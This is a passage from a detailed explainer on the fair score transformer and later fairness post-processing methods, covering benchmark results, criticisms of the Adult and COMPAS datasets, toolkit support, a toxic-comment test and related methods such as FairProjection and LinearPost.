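The disparate mistreatment method failed to converge on 4 of the 10 training sets for Adult with gender and on 9 of 10 for COMPAS with race. When it did converge on Adult, it had little effect. Wei and colleagues ran the method's published code with default parameter values. Their version of COMPAS had far more columns than the one Zafar and colleagues had used, mainly because it included descriptions of the criminal charge. With fewer features, the method performed about as well as FST on COMPAS and perhaps slightly worse on Adult, where it never brought the equalized-odds gap below 0.2.

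Fair empirical risk minimization has a linear version and a more flexible kernel version. The kernel version had not finished on the Adult dataset after 24 hours on a 32-core machine. FST's post-processing and batch variants clearly outperformed the linear version, even though they had to meet the stricter equalized-odds constraint.

These tests are good evidence of how practical the three methods' software was at the time, but weaker evidence about the ideas behind it, because better code or more tuning might have changed the results. The claim of a comparison with ten methods depends partly on these limited runs.

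### How much the comparison settles

Wei and colleagues designed FST, chose the ten methods to compare it with and ran all the experiments, so tests by other researchers carry extra weight. Wei's team did report the cases where FST lost, and they gave every method the same splits and classifier settings. They chose the other methods partly by whether code was available, so these may not have been the ten strongest methods of the time.

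The German credit results are largely inconclusive because the test sets are small. Each has 250 people, only about 37 of them in the smaller age group. If 70% of that group received a positive decision, the standard error of that rate would be about 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences being compared. Wei and colleagues also call the results inconclusive and include them mainly because the dataset is standard.

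Adult and COMPAS are large enough, but both were criticized as benchmarks soon afterwards. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and colleagues objected to Adult's income cutoff of $50,000. In the 1994 survey behind the data, that cutoff was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right about almost nine in ten of them. Ding and colleagues found that both the measured disparities and the accuracy lost in removing them change with the cutoff. FST's difficulty in equalizing decisions on Adult might therefore be larger or smaller with another cutoff.

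Bao and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), criticized using COMPAS and similar criminal justice data as generic benchmarks. Such data record arrests rather than crimes, and policing affects who gets arrested. If police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, a method can satisfy equalized odds on the recorded outcomes and still treat people unequally based on what they actually did. This criticism applies to every method in the comparison. The ranking on the recorded data still holds, but a good score is weaker evidence that a method would treat real defendants fairly.

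### Limits in practice

In the preprint, Wei and colleagues warn that FST depends on well-calibrated models of the outcome and, where necessary, of the protected attribute. A poorly calibrated model, such as one trained on too few cases, may produce transformed scores that miss the fairness target. The finite-sample bounds imply that this risk is smallest for mean score parity when the protected attribute is known.

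Thresholding the scores is another limit. In the accuracy plots, a small gap in average scores often came with a larger gap in decisions, so a user who plans to apply a threshold would do better to measure the disparity in the final decisions than to rely on the tolerance ε.

FST is vulnerable to distribution shift, a change in the population between training and use. Suppose a bank fits it to last year's applicants, and this year one group has much stronger credit histories. The old multipliers may then no longer equalize the groups' average scores. Refitting on the new applicants, as the batch variant does, can correct for this without waiting to see who repays. It can't correct for a change in how credit history relates to repayment, because the original scores would then be wrong too. Wei and colleagues note that most pre- and post-processing methods share this weakness. Their experiments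 don't measure its effect, because each test set came from the same dataset as its training set.

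## Fairness toolkits and later post-processing methods

Wei and colleagues took data and rival methods for their benchmark from AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, but FST has not become one of the toolkit's own methods. In June 2026, the toolkit's *Algorithms* page listed four post-processing methods, three that change yes-or-no decisions and one that reranks lists of candidates. The page also listed optimized pre-processing, an earlier method by Wei, Ramamurthy, Calmon and others. Ramamurthy is also a co-author of AI Fairness 360, so a lack of contact between the two projects doesn't explain FST's absence.

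### FST in fairness software

IBM offers FST in Watson OpenScale, its commercial service for monitoring deployed models. The service's Python library includes a "FairScore transformer", which IBM describes in *Metrics computation using Python SDK*. It requires version 3.0.14 or later of the library and version 4.0.7 or later of Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data platform. The page doesn't cite the 2020 paper, but the name, the inputs (scores from a two-class probabilistic classifier) and the goals all match. Users train the transformer and then apply it to a model's scores, either in a notebook or as a job on a computing cluster.

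The documentation gives FST's goals as "statistical parity or equalized odds" but doesn't mention that FST enforces them on average scores. The same page defines statistical parity difference as a gap in rates of favorable outcomes, which FST doesn't constrain.

In July 2026, IBM's *Metrics computation for ML models with the Python SDK* still listed the transformer and told users to train it first. This documentation shows that IBM offers the tool, but it is not evidence that any bank or hospital uses it or that it has made decisions fairer.

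Two other open-source libraries, Fairlearn and Holistic AI, offer different methods. In September 2025, Fairlearn had one post-processing technique, a threshold optimizer based on the work of Hardt and colleagues. It also includes the reductions method, the strongest alternative to FST in the benchmark. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation* page listed a dozen post-processing methods in June 2026, none of them FST. Its similarly named "FairScoreClassifier" is an in-processing method that builds fairness constraints into a new model.

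### A test on toxic comments

*Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to test FST on text. The team trained 14 language models to detect toxic comments and then post-processed the results. They used two datasets: Jigsaw, with about 1.8 million online comments for training and tuning, and HateXplain, with about 19,000 social media posts. The groups were made up of texts rather than people, so comments that mentioned religion, for example, formed one group and comments that didn't formed the other. A classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments about religion can silence the people who write them.

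The original FST code took hours on Jigsaw and sometimes failed to converge, because it searched numerically for each μᵢ in every round. Baldini and colleagues solved a cubic equation instead, the step that the journal version describes. This reduced fitting time to one or two minutes.

They also tuned the decision threshold together with the tolerance ε, because a smaller gap in average scores did not always mean a smaller gap in decisions. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates between comments that mention a topic and comments that don't. For BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, they report the following gaps on Jigsaw.

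| Topic of the comment | Gap before FST | Gap after FST |
|---|---|---|
| Religion (any) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Race (any) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gender or sexual orientation (any) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

They fitted FST only to the three broad topics, so the narrower topics that improved, such as comments about Muslims, did so without being constrained directly. Results for comments about LGBT people did not improve, even though the gap for the broad topic that contains them fell by half.

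The method of Hardt and colleagues was particularly effective at reducing the gap, but it lowered accuracy. On HateXplain, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless texts) sometimes fell by more than six percentage points. FST reduced the gap less there, and some of its gains on the tuning data disappeared on the test data. The test set has only 468 posts that mention religion, so the results could be quite noisy.

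The random seed used in training also had a large effect on the gap. For one large model on HateXplain, the gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 when only the seed changed, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Training several copies of a model and choosing the one with the smallest gap might therefore help as much as post-processing.

### FairProjection

FST handles only two classes, but some tasks involve more, such as assigning grades or predicting how severe a disease is. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, including Calmon, 2022) extended the approach to any number of classes and to groups that may overlap. Its method, FairProjection, grew out of *Model projection*, a 2020 paper by Wei, Ramamurthy, Calmon and others, which had assumed that the true probabilities were known.

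Write h_c(x) for the original probability of class c and h'_c(x) for the new one. FairProjection minimizes

E[Σ_c h_c(X) × f(h'_c(X) / h_c(X))]

under linear constraints on average scores, where f is a convex function that the user chooses. With two classes and f(t) = −log t, this equals FST's cross-entropy minus a term that doesn't depend on the new scores, so both methods have the same minimizer under the same constraints.

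The solution multiplies each original probability by a factor:

h'_c(x) = h_c(x) × φ(v_c(x) + γ(x)).

Here φ is the inverse of the derivative of f, v_c(x) combines the multipliers of the constraints that affect class c, and γ(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For f(t) = −log t, φ(u) is −1/u. The formula then gives r/r' = −(v₁ + γ) for the positive class and (1 − r)/(1 − r') = −(v₀ + γ) for the negative class. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes γ:

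r/r' − (1 − r)/(1 − r') = v₀ − v₁.

This is the equation behind FST's closed form, with μ = v₀ − v₁. Choosing f(t) = t log t instead gives the solution for Jiang and Nachum's direction of the divergence, so FairProjection contains both approaches as special cases.

FairProjection's standard constraints limit ratios, so a tolerance of 0.1 keeps each group's average within 10% of the overall average. If the overall average is 0.05, group averages must lie between 0.045 and 0.055, whereas FST with ε = 0.1 would allow anything up to 0.15. FairProjection also adds a small penalty on large multipliers, which makes the fitting problem better behaved but means its results on a finite sample won't exactly match FST's.

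Alghamdi and colleagues tested FairProjection on Adult, COMPAS and two education datasets, one covering about 1.4 million Brazilian students who took the national high school exam. With two classes, FairProjection and the reductions approach had the best and most consistent trade-offs between accuracy and equalized odds. On data from a US study of high school students, FairProjection cut the average gap in error rates from 0.17 to 0.04 and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

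It was also much faster than reductions. On the full Brazilian dataset it took about 11 minutes, most of it spent training the underlying classifier, compared with 224 minutes for reductions and 17 for the reject option. It is fast partly because it processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The evidence is weaker for more than two classes. When Alghamdi and colleagues divided the Brazilian exam scores into five bands, FairProjection reduced the disparity with very little loss of accuracy. But the original classifier was only 34% accurate, compared with 20% for random guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that performance may get worse as the number of groups, classes and constraints grows. They list FST in a table of features but leave it out of the main experiments, so those results don't show whether FairProjection improves on FST with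 two classes.

### Optimizing decisions instead of scores

Other researchers returned to the problem that Menon and Williamson had studied: finding the most accurate decisions that satisfy a fairness constraint. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the ordinary decisions and work out which ones to reverse. For statistical parity between groups A and B, where A has the higher approval rate, each decision gets a bias score

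s(x) = ±[Pr(A | x)/Pr(A) − Pr(B | x)/Pr(B)] / η(x),

with a plus sign for approvals and a minus sign for refusals. The numerator measures how much reversing the decision would reduce the disparity. The denominator η(x) is the probability that the decision is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so it measures how much accuracy the reversal would cost. The method reverses every decision whose bias score is above some cutoff.

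Suppose the groups are equal in size, the lender knows each applicant's group, and the usual threshold is 0.5. An approved applicant from group A with a 55% chance of repaying has a bias score of 2/0.1 = 20, and one with a 90% chance has a score of 2/0.8 = 2.5. A cutoff of 10 reverses the first approval but not the second. In effect, it raises group A's threshold to 0.6 and lowers group B's to 0.4, which is Menon and Williamson's rule with λ = 0.2.

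For equalized odds, the method needs two bias scores per person and reverses a decision if their weighted sum is above 1. Tightening the fairness constraint can undo reversals as well as add them. In a synthetic example, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 were no longer reversed at 0.01.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, handle any number of classes with an algorithm called LinearPost. It gives each class y a cost,

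r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) × w(y, k),

and chooses the cheapest one. In this formula r(x, y) is the probability that y is the wrong answer, g(x, k) is the probability that the person belongs to group k, and w(y, k) is a surcharge or discount for giving answer y to that group. In the lending example, a surcharge of 0.1 on approvals in group A and a discount of 0.1 on refusals again produce a threshold of 0.6. A linear program finds the values of w, and it needs only unlabeled data once the two sets of probabilities are available.

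Like FST, both methods can work with an estimate of the protected attribute. If the estimate is poor, LinearPost's error bounds allow a loss of accuracy that grows in proportion to 1/α as the tolerance α shrinks. But LinearPost can still meet the fairness constraint if its estimates of group membership are right on average among people with the same predictions.

### Comparisons by other researchers

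Xian and Zhao, who did not work on FST, compared LinearPost with FairProjection, bias scoring, and two in-processing methods (reductions and adversarial training). They ran five tasks without the protected attribute: Adult, COMPAS, a census dataset of 1.66 million people with two income classes, the same dataset with five, and a set of 393,423 biographies sorted into 28 occupations. All the post-processing methods started from the same predictions, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

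LinearPost had the best trade-offs in most cases, especially with more than two classes. Reductions and adversarial training could reach higher accuracy but usually couldn't reduce the disparity as far. FairProjection ran out of memory when enforcing equalized odds with more than two classes. This is a serious limitation because the method's main purpose is to handle many classes.

This comparison is weak evidence about FST. Xian and Zhao used the version of FairProjection that minimizes the reversed divergence, not the cross-entropy version that includes FST. They also judged every method by the accuracy and fairness of its decisions, which LinearPost optimizes directly, whereas FairProjection optimizes scores. Xian and Zhao were testing their own method, LinearPost, just as FST's inventors tested theirs in the FST benchmark.

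A larger study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), supports post-processing as a general approach. Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets and found that post-processing the most accurate model gave trade-offs at least as good as those of every other method they could feasibly run. They argue that earlier comparisons were misleading partly because the methods started from different underlying models, so a better model could look like a better fairness method. Hardt co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the post-processing baseline, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The result is also about decisions, so it doesn't show whether FST's scores are better or worse than those of other methods.

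### Other ways to make scores fair

Unlike FST, the Fair Interpolation Method (FAIM) has a setting for calibration. It remaps scores to reach the user's chosen trade-off between calibration within groups, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The early software release on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, was version 0.0.2. It could rerun the experiments from the FAIM paper but had no general interface for applying the method to a user's own scores.

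Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues propose a method closer to FST's design. They change a classifier's probabilities as little as possible under covariance constraints, but measure the change with a mixture of absolute and squared differences instead of cross-entropy. If the protected attribute has two values, its covariance with the score is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average scores, where p is one group's share of the population. Limiting that covariance therefore enforces mean score parity with a rescaled tolerance.

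Recent work also considers rankings, since a hospital may treat the patients with the highest scores first. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) use xAUC, the probability that a random positive case from one group outranks a random negative case from the other, and try to make it similar in both directions. In the earlier two-group lending example, a repaying applicant from group A outranks a defaulting one from group B 56% of the time, and the figure is 89% with the groups swapped. FST's transformation changes these figures to 75% and 67%, counting ties as half. This removes most of the imbalance, although FST's constraints neither target it nor guarantee its reduction.

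FairPOT leaves the advantaged group's scores unchanged and moves only the top share of the disadvantaged group's scores toward the advantaged group's distribution. The user chooses the share. Liu and colleagues chose this design because matching the full distributions, as Wasserstein post-processing does, can move scores far from their original values. They report better trade-offs than existing post-processing methods on synthetic, public and clinical data.

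Franks and Miroshnikov, who work at the US credit card company Discover, point out in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) that US law bars lenders from using protected attributes in credit decisions and requires them to tell applicants the reasons for a refusal. They subtract a weighted sum of simple functions from the original model's output and choose the weights to balance accuracy against bias. Because the correction is a weighted sum, the new model's explanation is the original model's explanation minus the weighted explanations of those functions. FST's formula is nonlinear, so its effect can't be separated out as easily.

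Franks and Miroshnikov also measure bias across thresholds, because a model's developers often don't know which threshold the business will use. One of their measures is the average gap in approval rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This measure is 0.4 in the earlier example of one group with uniform scores and one with split scores, even though mean score parity holds exactly.

Methods that optimize decisions don't solve this problem either. If a lender changes its threshold after fitting LinearPost, the fairness guarantee no longer holds and the lender has to refit the method. Xian and Zhao describe it as an open problem to find, by post-processing alone, scores that are fair at every threshold and give the best possible decisions at each one.
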